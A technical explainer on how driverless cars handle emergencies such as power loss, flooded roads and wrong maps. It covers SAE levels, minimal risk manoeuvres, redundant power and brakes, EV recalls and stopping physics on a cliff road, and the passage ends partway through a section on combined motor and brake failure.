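# Emergency handling in driverless cars: power loss, flooded roads and wrong maps

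## What a driverless car must do when it cannot carry on

In a driverless car, hardware and software called the automated driving system (ADS) do all the driving, and nobody on board has to watch the road. Emergency handling is the part of the ADS's job that begins when a trip cannot go on as planned because something in the car has failed or the road ahead is unusable. In an ordinary car, the driver would brake, look for a place to pull in, get the passengers out and phone for help. The designers of a driverless car have to provide for each of these actions in advance.

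Two imagined cases show how different the problems can be. In the first, a car carrying two passengers loses its electrical supply while descending a mountain road, with rock on one side and a drop on the other. There is no shoulder for the next few hundred metres, the bends hide the car from traffic behind, and gravity keeps it rolling whether or not the motor works. With whatever electricity remains, the car has to slow down, hold its lane and stop where a following lorry will not hit it.

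In the other case, every part of the car works. Its map shows a low bridge over a creek, but a storm has raised the creek above the bridge deck, as can happen in a flood like the one in San Antonio. The map still gives a route, lane lines and a speed limit for crossing the bridge, so driving normally would take the car into the floodwater.

### Who takes over

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers and other technical experts. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In emergencies, the levels matter mainly because they determine who is the fallback, meaning whoever responds when the system can no longer drive normally.

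| Level | Normal driving | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; a human driver supervises | The driver |
| 3 | The ADS drives, under defined conditions | A person who must respond to an alert or an obvious malfunction |
| 4 | The ADS drives, under defined conditions | The ADS |
| 5 | The ADS drives wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could | The ADS |

The most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 system prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. On the mountain road, the car would need electricity even for those seconds. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when a clear shoulder is available, but J3016 reserves Level 4 for systems that can bring the car to safety whenever the need arises. Anyone inside an engaged Level 4 car is a passenger and may be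 asleep. To reduce crash risk, designers may block passengers from taking over, and some cars lack the controls to do so. The Zoox robotaxi, for example, has no brake pedal, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*.

Level 5 automation would not solve the bridge problem. SAE International lists flooded roads, white-out snow and glare ice among the conditions that might stop both a human driver and a Level 5 system. The system would then pull over and wait.

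Manufacturers assign a level according to what the design is meant to do, and J3016 states that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. "Level 4" therefore means that the ADS is supposed to handle the mountain road alone, but it doesn't show a buyer or regulator whether the system can. A new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September. It describes Level 4 as automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", which makes the fallback part of the label, and states that the document "is not a safety standard". Binding rules have to come from governments. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, includes requirements for when and how a car carries out its minimal-risk strategy, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory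 national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

### Where the car may drive, and how it stops

The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, hours, speeds, types of road) under which an ADS "is specifically designed to function". NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, set such limits when it let Zoox run demonstration cars on public roads. It barred them from heavy rain, from winds above 25 mph and from paved roads with "very wet, flooded, or icy surface conditions". NHTSA's letter also allows a car to depart temporarily from those limits where it needs to do so to react safely to a sudden emergency. This matters because a storm can put a car outside its domain mid-trip with people on board, and the car must still drive itself to safety.

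A driverless car that cannot or should not continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, describes the purpose more broadly as reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". The broader wording is better suited to flooded roads, where a stopped car can fill with water without being hit by another vehicle.

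In J3016, "fallback" means the response itself, which at Levels 4 and 5 includes the driving between the failure and the stop. A more specific term for that driving is "minimal risk manoeuvre", which J3016 does not define. ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, a catalogue entry for the international standard on the subject, describes the manoeuvre as the response by which an ADS performs the fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition. The standard (ISO, 2024) distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and ties the choice to the state of the vehicle and the traffic around it. It does not cover how the car detects that it needs a manoeuvre, which is most of the problem in the case of the flooded bridge.

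A high-definition (HD) map is a stored, lane-level model of the road that the ADS compares with what its sensors detect. J3016 does not define the term, but it gives an example of a Level 3 system that uses a digital map, combined sensor readings and the car in front to cross a short stretch of road with obscured lane lines. The map fills in what the sensors cannot make out, which is helpful when lane paint is worn. It could be fatal when muddy water hides a bridge, because the map still shows lanes on a road surface that may no longer be there.

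In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the ADS continues to do all the driving. J3016's examples are providing a new path around unannounced roadworks and confirming that a large object in the lane is only an empty bag. In remote driving, the remote person steers, brakes and accelerates. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguishes the two by responsibility, since under remote assistance the computer stays in charge of driving and, implicitly, of safety. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, likewise describes assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

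Regulators have tightly restricted remote driving. NHTSA allowed it for the Zoox cars only to recover or reposition them and for other brief field operations. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, as quoted in a paper on remote intervention by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry. A designer working under either rule should not count on a remote operator to steer a failing car down a mountain, and an electrical failure might well cut the car's radio link anyway.

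### Three meanings of "loss of power"

People use the phrase for faults that have little in common, and a response that suits one can be useless for another.

Loss of drive means the motor no longer turns the wheels, for example because the driving battery is empty or a driveshaft has snapped. The computers, sensors, steering and brakes run on a separate low-voltage supply (12 or 48 volts), so for the time being the car can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, but it cannot accelerate or climb. On a level road in heavy traffic, it may run out of speed before it reaches the side. Going downhill, it can coast some distance to a better place to stop, provided the brakes hold.

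Loss of the low-voltage supply is much worse, because the car cannot drive at all without it. In J3016's example of a sound response, a Level 4 car's main electrical system fails and its ADS uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. If the backup fails too, the ADS stops working and cannot perform the fallback. The vehicle itself may still have what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, which is separate from the ADS and brings the car to a controlled stop "wherever the vehicle happens to be". That may be tolerable on a straight suburban street, but on the mountain road it could leave the car on the inside of a blind bend.

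Loss of mains electricity happens outside the car. In a city-wide outage such as the San Francisco blackout, traffic signals, street lamps and chargers stop working, and mobile phone masts may fail too. Under J3016, this would not be a system failure, because the term covers only malfunctions in the automation or the vehicle. The ADS must still determine whether it can drive safely in these conditions. A car that treats dark signals as a fault in its own systems may stop unnecessarily.

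### Three kinds of map mismatch

A map mismatch occurs when the stored map differs from the physical road in a way that matters for driving. Mismatches vary in how long they last and in what the sensors can detect.

A map may be out of date because the road has changed permanently, for example because a city has replaced a crossroads with a roundabout or moved a lane. The sensors have a fair chance of detecting such a change, since there are now kerbs and markings that the map doesn't show. The ADS should follow the actual road layout if it can do so safely, and the map should be corrected for every car that uses it.

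A temporary closure makes an otherwise correct map wrong until the road reopens. In J3016's example of unannounced roadworks, the car reports that it cannot get past, and a remote assistant supplies a path. Changing the permanent map would be a mistake because the closure will end, so the fleet needs a warning that expires.

The flooded bridge is harder, because the road may match the map exactly and still be impassable. If the approach, railings and signs are all as mapped, a check that compares shapes may find nothing wrong and even raise the system's confidence. A map of lanes does not record whether the surface will carry a car, so the ADS has to look for the hazard itself (water, ice, a gap in the deck) and be able to overrule the map even when it matches. There may also be no way around the obstacle, so turning back is often the right response.

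### From detection to rescue

Whatever the cause, the response has six parts.

1. Detect the problem. On the mountain road this is a measurement inside the car, such as a falling voltage. At the bridge the sensors have to pick out water where the map has road.
2. Judge what still works. For the failing car, that means which brakes, steering motors and sensors remain, and how long the reserve will feed them. For the car at the bridge it means the state of the road, including the road behind.
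3. Choose a stop or a detour. J3016 mentions weighing the relative risks of driving on, pulling off the road and stopping in place.
4. Carry it out, perhaps at reduced speed and with gentler steering, in what J3016 calls a "limp-home mode".
5. Call for help. In J3016's example the car parks first and then summons assistance. If the supply is dying, it may be wiser to send the message while the radio still works.
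6. Protect the people. Someone or something has to warn approaching traffic, tell passengers whether to stay in or get out, and make sure that the doors open.

The order is not rigid. A lay-by that looked free may turn out to be full, and the ADS must then choose again with less reserve. ISO allows for this by setting out which switches between types of manoeuvre a car may make on the way.

Under J3016, the fallback ends when the car reaches its minimal risk condition. Managing an emergency after that is part of fleet operations, the work of the company that runs the cars. NHTSA made some of this work a condition of Zoox's permission, requiring staff trained in passenger safety and emergency response, and field personnel ready at all times to go to a car and move it. A designer who plans only as far as the minimal risk condition will leave out the last of the six parts, when people may still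 die if the car is on a cliff or in a flood.

### Why stopping at once is often wrong

The simplest emergency response is to brake to a halt, which takes little sensing or electricity and is sometimes the best option available. Under J3016, stopping within the current travel path is one way to achieve a minimal risk condition. Regulatory drafting material reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, gives a similar range of end states, from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

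But a car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard. Other drivers may come round a bend and find it there, and it can delay an ambulance that its own passengers need. NHTSA required Zoox to report, along with crashes, any case in which a car stood in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help.

Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes judging whether a lane stop is acceptable by comparing two minimal risk conditions. The *attainable* condition is the best that this ADS can manage in its present state, and the *expected* condition is what a working ADS should achieve with this vehicle on this road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so a lane stop meets both tests. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, the ADS may again have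 no better option than to stop in its lane. But the vehicle itself could still have reached the shoulder, so the ADS has failed, even if it did the best it could. An inadequate backup power supply is also a failure, because people are still entitled to expect what a working ADS could achieve.

The proposal's author concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, might belong to either. The alternative still seems worse, because if any stop the system can manage counts as minimal risk, every system that can stop the car qualifies as Level 4.

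On the mountain road, the car is expected to keep rolling under control to the first place where it can leave the lane, provided the brakes, steering and reserve will last that far. If they will not, stopping earlier in the lane is less dangerous. At the bridge, the car should stop at once if it is about to enter the water. If the creek is still rising, a car parked at its edge with the brake on is stable for only a few minutes, so it must be able to back away uphill.

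## Keeping brakes, steering and computers working when the car loses power

A driverless car that has to roll under control to the next gap in a rock wall needs electricity the whole way. In most ordinary cars, the driver's hands and feet can still supply some of the force for steering and braking if the power assistance fails. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so it needs a computer to calculate every steering and braking action and an electric motor or valve to carry it out.

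### The path from the battery to the brakes

An electric car stores nearly all its energy in a high-voltage battery, typically at about 400 or 800 volts. Heavy switches called contactors connect that battery to the drive motor and to a converter. The converter steps the voltage down for the low-voltage supply and keeps a small 12 or 48 volt battery charged. The low-voltage supply runs the computers, sensors, steering and brakes, as well as the radio, door locks and hazard lights.

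The driving battery also depends on the small low-voltage battery. The contactor, a switch that connects the driving battery to the rest of the car, stays closed only while current flows through its coil, and that current normally comes from the low-voltage supply. A flat low-voltage battery can therefore stop a car whose driving battery is nearly full.

| What fails | What stops | What still works |
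|---|---|---|
| Driving battery or contactor | The motor, and usually the converter too | Computers, steering and brakes, until the small battery is empty |
| Converter | Charging of the small battery | Everything, including drive, until the small battery is empty |
| Low-voltage supply, with no backup | Computers, sensors, powered steering and brakes, and soon the motor | A parking brake that is already on |
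| One computer | Whatever that computer controlled | The rest of the car, if a second computer can take over |
| One steering motor or brake actuator | Part or all of that function | The rest, if a duplicate exists on a live supply |

On a descent, the motor normally slows the car by feeding energy back into the battery. An open contactor also prevents this, so the friction brakes have to do all the braking just as their power supply starts to run down.

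### Recalls of cars that lost drive

The most detailed public evidence on a broken converter comes from ordinary electric cars made by Hyundai and Kia. In these cars a single box, the integrated charging control unit, charges the 12-volt battery. According to Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-868* (2024), certain electrical loads can destroy a transistor in the box, after which a fuse may open and the 12-volt battery stops charging. The car warns its driver and keeps going, at first with full power and then with less and less, until the 12-volt battery is empty and the car loses all drive. NHTSA's *PE23011 Close Resume*, which closed the US regulator's investigation, lists overcurrent, excess voltage at the end of charging and heat among the causes.

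The first US recall, in March 2024, covered 98,878 Hyundai and Genesis cars and 48,232 Kias, and followed a recall of nearly 170,000 cars in South Korea, according to Green Car Reports. Kia's *Basis of Safety Defect Determination* records an EV6 that reportedly lost drive again after the repair, and Hyundai received similar reports. A second recall in November covered 145,642 Hyundai and Genesis cars, and Kia's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-867* (2024) lists 62,872 EV6s. Each company estimated that 1% of its recalled cars had the defect. By April 2026, dealers had completed the recall work on 132,509 of the Hyundai and Genesis cars, about 91%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V868* (2026). CarComplaints reports in *Hyundai ICCU Problems Cause Class Action Lawsuit* that two drivers have since sued the manufacturer of the charging unit, alleging that the replacements are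 just as defective.

Hyundai's *Requested Chronology of Events Leading Up to Decision* (2024) describes three sets of tests of how long a car could keep driving after a converter fault. In the first, the car had full power for 22 minutes and kept moving for up to 45. With several accessories switched on, it had full power for 11 minutes and kept moving for 33 in all. Hyundai and NHTSA engineers also ran a deliberately harsh test, with accessories on and a track full of turns and inclines. Full power lasted 10 minutes, and the car stalled after 21 to 26. Steering and braking draw on the 12-volt battery, so driving time on a mountain road would be near the short end of the range.

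Hyundai had confirmed 57 US incidents between late March and early November 2024, none involving a crash or injury. But some drivers had far less time than the tests suggest. They lost power immediately after a warning lamp came on, according to NHTSA's closing text, reprinted by CarComplaints. This may be because their small batteries were already weak. Designers should plan around the charge a battery can deliver on the day, which may be well below its labelled capacity.

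A driverless car would also drain the battery faster, because its computers and sensors use the same supply. Suppose a 12-volt battery holds 600 watt-hours (Wh) and an ordinary car empties it in 45 minutes, which is an average load of 800 watts. If automated driving adds 1,000 watts, the battery lasts 20 minutes. If the ordinary car would have emptied it in only 21 minutes, the driverless one would do so in about 13. These loads are invented, but they illustrate why a time measured in a car with a human driver is a poor guide to how long a robotaxi's battery would last.

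Hyundai's first recall for the defect included 14 cars that the driverless-car company Motional was evaluating as robotaxis. Hyundai's service bulletin *DTC P1A9096 CHECK FOR ICCU & FUSE REPLACEMENT & ICCU SOFTWARE UPDATE* (2024) extends the second recall's repair to the Ioniq 5 robotaxi. In the ordinary car, the warnings are lamps, a chime, messages and sluggish acceleration. Hyundai judged that these gave occupants enough time to notice, but a passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi may notice none of them. The ADS therefore has to receive the fault as data and start looking for somewhere to stop while the car still has full power.

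NHTSA (2025) announced a recall of 12,963 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars because a contactor in the battery pack might fail. If the contactor opens while the car is moving, pressing the accelerator does nothing, according to Tesla's letter to owners, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Recalls Almost 13,000 EVs Over Risk of Battery Power Loss* (2025) reported that drive could be lost without warning and cited 36 warranty claims and 26 field reports.

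The fault may still have been detectable before the trip. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V690*, the company's investigation began with parked cars that would not go into drive, and engineers found high resistance in their contactor coils. A robotaxi operator could measure that resistance at the depot and keep any car with a high reading off the road.

### How much energy a safe stop takes

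Suppose that the computers, sensors, steering and brakes together draw an average of 2 kilowatts while the car finds a place to stop, and that this takes 60 seconds. The energy needed is

2,000 watts × 60 seconds = 120,000 joules, or about 33 Wh.

That minute uses roughly 5% of the 600 Wh battery in the earlier example. At 30 km/h the car covers 500 metres, enough to pass the stretch of mountain road that has no shoulder. If the nearest safe place is two kilometres away, reaching it at the same speed and load takes four minutes and 133 Wh.

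A battery's power can be a tighter limit than its energy. Drawing 2 kilowatts takes about 167 amperes from a 12-volt battery, against 42 from a 48-volt one. A sharp swerve under braking can push demand well above the average, and the voltage of an old or cold battery may then sag until a computer restarts, even with plenty of energy left. A restart halfway round a bend would be disastrous. The designer therefore has to test the worst few seconds of the manoeuvre as well as the whole minute, using the weakest battery the operator would allow on the road.

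The ADS also needs to keep estimating how much reserve power is left. If the reserve will last for only 300 metres, the ADS must rule out a lay-by 500 metres away.

### Two supplies, two ways to steer and brake

A fail-operational system can keep working after any single fault, though perhaps in reduced form. Much of the electronics in ordinary cars simply switches off when something goes wrong, leaving the driver to cope. A driverless car cannot safely switch off its steering on a bend, so it needs a second way of doing everything the emergency stop requires.

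To keep its brakes, steering and computers working after a power failure, a driverless car first needs two low-voltage supplies, each with its own battery. A fast electronic switch between them has to open when one side develops a short circuit, or the voltage will drop on both. Each supply should feed a complete set of equipment: a computer, enough sensors to see the road, a means of steering and a means of braking. If one supply instead feeds both steering motors and the other feeds both brake actuators, a single fault in the first supply can leave the car unable to steer, even though it has two steering motors.

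One common brake design pairs an electric booster with the pump in the stability-control unit, since either can build pressure in the brake lines. Steering can use a motor with two sets of windings and two controllers. If one half fails, the other may still steer the car, but with less force, so the car should slow down and avoid tight turns.

The second computer does not need to be able to complete the trip. While the main computer is working, it can send the second computer an updated plan for a safe stop several times a second. If those messages stop, the second computer carries out the last plan it received. That plan soon becomes outdated. For example, a cyclist may have moved into the lay-by, so the second computer also needs its own sensors and enough software to detect the change.

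Parking brakes are the easiest part to protect. In a typical electric parking brake, a small motor turns a screw that presses the pads against the disc, and friction in the screw holds them there without power. The brake still needs electricity to engage and release, so a car stopped on a slope must set it before the reserve power runs out. If the car relies instead on hydraulic pressure from a powered pump, it may begin to roll when the battery dies.

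These measures protect against a single fault. Once one power supply has failed, the car has no backup left, so it should end the trip even if it is still driving normally.

### Faults that take out both channels

Duplicate equipment looks extraordinarily safe if the two channels fail independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

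1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

If 1% of failures have a cause that hits both channels, the car loses both about once in 10 million hours (1% of 1 in 100,000). That is a thousand times more often than in the first calculation. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, covers 10 million hours in about eleven months, so the operator should expect roughly one such failure a year instead of one in about nine centuries.

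The starting figure of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration. As a very rough comparison, if Hyundai's recalled cars each drove for one hour a day, the 57 confirmed incidents would be about one per 575,000 hours of driving. The true rate of charging-unit failures could be considerably higher, because a company's count of confirmed incidents doesn't include every breakdown.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault or event disables several parts, and the recalls suggest ways this could happen to a car with two power supplies. Hyundai's remedy included new software that raises the converter's output voltage gradually. If a car had two converters running the old software, both could be exposed to the same surge. Two battery packs could also share a production fault. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V068* (2026), which concerns 27 cars, describes packs that workers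 had taken off the line for rework and that could go back on at a point that bypassed the check on bolt tightness. Loose bolts could cause arcing or push the car into a fail-safe mode with limited drivability, and Hyundai lists no advance warning. Driving into water could also disable two healthy supplies if they were mounted side by side under the floor.

A third power supply would not help if the same software bug or the same water disabled all three. It is usually better to make the supplies differ, with batteries in different parts of the car, wiring along different routes and converters from different manufacturers. This costs more and gives mechanics more kinds of parts to service, and some events, such as a crash that crushes both sides of the car, could still disable every supply.

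Backups can also fail unnoticed, since a car may run for months without needing them. Suppose the backup also fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and only a check every 1,000 hours would reveal the failure. A dead backup then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so it has a 0.5% chance of being dead at any moment. The main channel will fail without a working backup about once in 20 million hours. That is half the rate from shared failures, and the car can nearly eliminate this risk by putting a real load on the backup before every trip.

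### What ISO 26262 and the UN rules require

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for preventing harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. It requires the manufacturer to work out what could happen if each function failed, and to rate each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard does not specifically require two batteries.

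If power steering fails in an ordinary car, the manufacturer can argue that most people would manage to hold the wheel and pull over. Nobody in a robotaxi can do that, so it would be hard to justify any grade but D for a total loss of steering at speed. For that grade, the 2018 edition suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The duplicate channels in the example above miss this target by a factor of ten because of their shared failures.

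The standard also requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever a design relies on two channels being independent. If the car cannot reach a safe state at once, the manufacturer must show that the car can keep operating until it does. For the mountain road, this means someone should have justified the 60 seconds.

Two United Nations regulations set more concrete tests. They apply in Europe, Japan and other countries that have adopted them, but the United States has its own standards. (Zoox is seeking a partial exemption from the American one on brakes.)

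R13-H covers the brakes of passenger cars. Working brakes must slow the car by at least 6.43 metres per second squared, and the braking that remains after a failure must slow it by at least 2.44. From 50 km/h on a level road, the car would stop in about 15 and 40 metres respectively, excluding reaction time. On a 10% downhill slope, the longer distance grows to about 66 metres, so a car on a mountain road with one braking circuit left has to slow down well before a bend. If the braking command is sent electrically and its energy source fails, the stored energy must be enough for 20 full brake applications, after which the brakes must still respond over their full range. The parking brake must hold a loaded car on a 20% slope by purely mechanical means.

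Under R79, which covers steering, a driver must still be able to steer a car with ordinary power assistance after the assistance fails, using no more than a set force at the wheel. If the steering depends entirely on power, the car must be able to complete at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h after the energy supply fails, with each loop 40 metres across. That is about 6 kilometres and 36 minutes of driving, far more than a one-minute reserve could support.

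Both regulations were developed for human drivers, and R79 long excluded fully autonomous steering from its scope. Passing these tests therefore shows that the brakes and steering have energy in reserve, but not that the computers and sensors controlling them will keep running as long. A robotaxi with enough stored energy for 20 brake applications still cannot brake or steer safely if its cameras have lost power.

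### What Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have published

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives the fullest account of the three in its public safety report. The report describes a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop, a secondary braking system, steering with independent controllers and separate power supplies, and independent power sources for the critical driving systems. This closely matches the fail-operational pattern, but the report does not give the size of the power reserve, how long it lasts or what share of faults could disable both a system and its backup.

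Zoox has said that its robotaxi has a 133 kilowatt-hour driving battery and can run for up to 16 hours on a charge, but these figures do not establish how long the brakes would work if the converter failed. Zoox gave NHTSA much more information, including nine appendices and answers to follow-up questions about the vehicle's design, to support its request to build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. According to the Federal Register, the public docket contains only redacted versions because Zoox asked for confidential treatment of parts of the material. Zoox may have good commercial reasons for this, but outsiders have to rely on NHTSA to check the redacted material.

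In 2019, Tesla presented a driving computer with two processors on separate power supplies, so that one could keep working if the other failed. This solves only part of the problem, because a working computer cannot steer the car if the steering motor has no power. When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, it discussed price and wireless charging but did not explain what would power the brakes and steering after a fault.

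None of these descriptions gives an engineer enough information to repeat the calculations above for the actual car. The engineer would need the usable energy in the backup supply on a cold day, the peak load during a swerve, the result of a test with one supply disconnected at speed, and the analysis of common causes of failure. A regulator can demand all four, and I see no obvious commercial secret in a statement such as "this car can drive for three minutes after losing its main supply".

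### Cars that ran flat while waiting

On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in northern San Francisco to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, and Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock as people tried to leave. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, and roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them away.

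ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded Waymos, while SlashGear put the number at around a dozen. Neither reported how many cars ran out of charge, or how much charge those cars had when the jam began. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*).

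The cars appear to have used up their energy by running their computers, sensors and air conditioning while stationary. Nothing in these reports suggests that a converter or contactor had broken. An operator that plans only for distance will miss this drain, because a car three kilometres from its depot seems to need almost no energy to get back.

The reserve has to cover waiting as well as driving:

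reserve = distance to a charger × energy per kilometre + standing load × waiting time.

A car that uses 0.25 kWh per kilometre and draws 2 kilowatts at a standstill needs 3.75 kWh to reach a charger 15 kilometres away, and another 8 kWh if it is stuck in a four-hour jam on the way. It should therefore stop accepting trips and head for a charger when it has about 12 kWh left (15% of an 80 kWh battery), plus a margin for hills and battery ageing. The operator could set this threshold higher when it expects crowds, such as on the evening of a big fireworks display.

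A car stuck in a stationary queue can also save energy by shutting down whatever it does not need. It cannot shut down completely, since it has to detect when traffic moves or an ambulance needs to pass, and passengers may need cooling on a hot night. When the charge falls below some level, the car should use what remains to get out of the traffic lane, because if the battery runs out there, a tow truck will have to get through the same jam to move it.

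The small low-voltage reserve also needs to power the car after it stops, since hazard lights may keep a lorry from hitting it on a mountain road at night. The 33 Wh calculated earlier is only enough to bring the car to a stop. If the hazard lights, radio, door locks and passenger intercom together draw 100 watts, running them for an hour takes another 100 Wh, three times the energy needed to stop.

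Jams can spread the problem from one robotaxi to the next. On the same evening, a Waymo broke down at the corner of Lake and Arguello, and other robotaxis queued behind it although they could have gone around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. The cause of the breakdown isn't clear. But every car waiting in a line like this uses up its own charge, so an operator that assumes batteries go flat independently will have too few tow trucks.

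## Choosing where to stop, with a cliff road as the example

The ADS has to pick a stopping place that the failing car can reach with its remaining energy, and a manoeuvre that its working parts can still carry out. A mountain road leaves little room for error because the car may have less than a metre to spare on either side of its lane.

### The three manoeuvres in ISO 23793-1

ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024), the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, covers two ways of stopping in the traffic lane. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes on a straight course, and in an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay between the lane boundaries. The road shoulder stop (type 3) belongs to the second part of the standard, which is still a committee draft.

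The table is an engineering estimate of the least equipment each manoeuvre needs, not a list from the standard.

| Manoeuvre | Actuators | Sensors | Map data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Wheel speed, and a view ahead | None |
| In-lane stop | Brakes and steering | The same, plus cameras or laser scanners to find the lane | Lane boundaries, where paint is missing |
| Road shoulder stop | Brakes, steering, indicators and often the motor | The same, plus a view to the side and rear | Position, length and width of the shoulder |

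On a road with no visible markings, ISO's definition of a lane boundary allows the car to work out the edge from its position on a digital map. An in-lane stop is then only as accurate as the map and the position fix. If their combined error is a metre, a car with 0.8 metres to spare may stop with its wheels over the edge while calculating that it is inside the lane.

A car may be able to stop in its lane even without cameras. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a research review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a "Blind Safe Stop" from 2020 for a power blackout that removes all external positioning. The car uses only its wheel speeds and the angle of its steering gear. Errors grow with distance, so this suits short stops. If the car's heading is one degree out, it will be about 0.26 metres off its path after 15 metres and more than a metre off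 after 60.

The aim of a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to ISO, is to stop in the "safest achievable way", which is not necessarily the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in its lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. On a cliff road, a false alarm from a brief sensor fault could therefore commit an otherwise working car to stopping on a bend.

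### Losing the steering on a bend

Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) round a bend with a radius of 60 metres. The rock is on the inside of the bend and the drop is on the outside. The steering fails and the front wheels straighten. If the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², it stops in

11.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 15.4 metres.

Over that distance the car goes straight while the lane curves away from it. It ends up off its intended path by

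√(60² + 15.4²) − 60 = about 2 metres.

| Braking | Stopping distance | Distance off the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 31 m | 7.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 15 m | 2 m |
| 6.3 m/s² | 10 m | 0.8 m |

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so if its steering fails, it needs to brake at about 6.3 m/s² to stay in the lane. Hard braking is then better than gentle braking, even though passengers and following drivers would normally prefer gentle braking.

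That is a very hard stop. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades driving situations by how hard a driverless car would have to brake. When another vehicle cuts in, it classes the situation as high-risk if the required deceleration is 4.41 to 7.06 m/s², and as infeasible if it is higher.

The simple calculation also underestimates the braking needed. It follows the centre of the car, but the outer front corner crosses the lane edge first. In a car 4.5 metres long, keeping that corner inside the lane takes a deceleration of about 8 m/s². On a 10% descent, the brakes must supply roughly 0.9 m/s² more to counter gravity. Detection also takes time. If 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes act, the car has already travelled 3.3 of its 10 metres. Zheng and colleagues criticise most research on emergency stops for assuming that the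 car can detect a fault perfectly.

At 40 km/h, a car that loses all its steering at the start of this bend will probably leave its lane whatever the software does. The best protection is to arrive more slowly, because the braking needed falls with the square of the speed. At 30 km/h, the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² by the simple calculation, or 4.5 m/s² with the front corner included. After losing one of its two steering channels, a car should take every remaining bend slowly enough to stop within its lane if the other fails.

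The wheels might instead jam at their current angle. The car would then keep turning, and moderate braking would hold it in the lane until the bend tightened or straightened. The two failures need different responses, so the ADS needs a working steering-angle sensor to detect which has happened.

If the steering motor has duplicate windings, a fault is more likely to weaken the steering than to disable it. Driver-assistance systems give some idea of the effect, because their manufacturers limit the steering force to avoid startling the driver. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping systems in cars on sale, includes a sharp curve on which a car strayed more than 1.2 metres, which would take it out of its lane on the cliff road. Slowing from 40 to 28 km/h halves the sideways force needed to follow the bend.

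The planning software must also account for the damage. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best path for the next few seconds, carries out the first part and calculates again. The diagnosed fault is included in the model so that the planner can allow for a failed power-steering system. The diagnosis must be correct, because a planner that overestimates the remaining steering force will choose a path that the car cannot follow.

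Another possibility is to turn the car by driving or braking its wheels by different amounts. *Steeringless Drifting* (2026) describes a one-tenth-scale vehicle with a separate motor for each wheel and no steering. It held stable circles and drove figures of eight while sliding at an angle of about 20 degrees. At that angle, a full-size car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide would take up 3.3 metres of a 3.5-metre lane. The method also needs all the motors, which may not work in a car with a failing electrical supply. It looks more promising as a way to help weak steering than as a replacement for failed steering.

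### When the motor and the brakes have both failed

A car with neither drive nor brakes speeds up on a descent. A 10% slope accelerates it by almost 1 m/s², and rolling resistance reduces that by about a tenth. If we ignore air drag, the car gains about 0.9 m/s every second. In ten seconds, it goes from 40 to over 70 km/h and covers about 155 metres.

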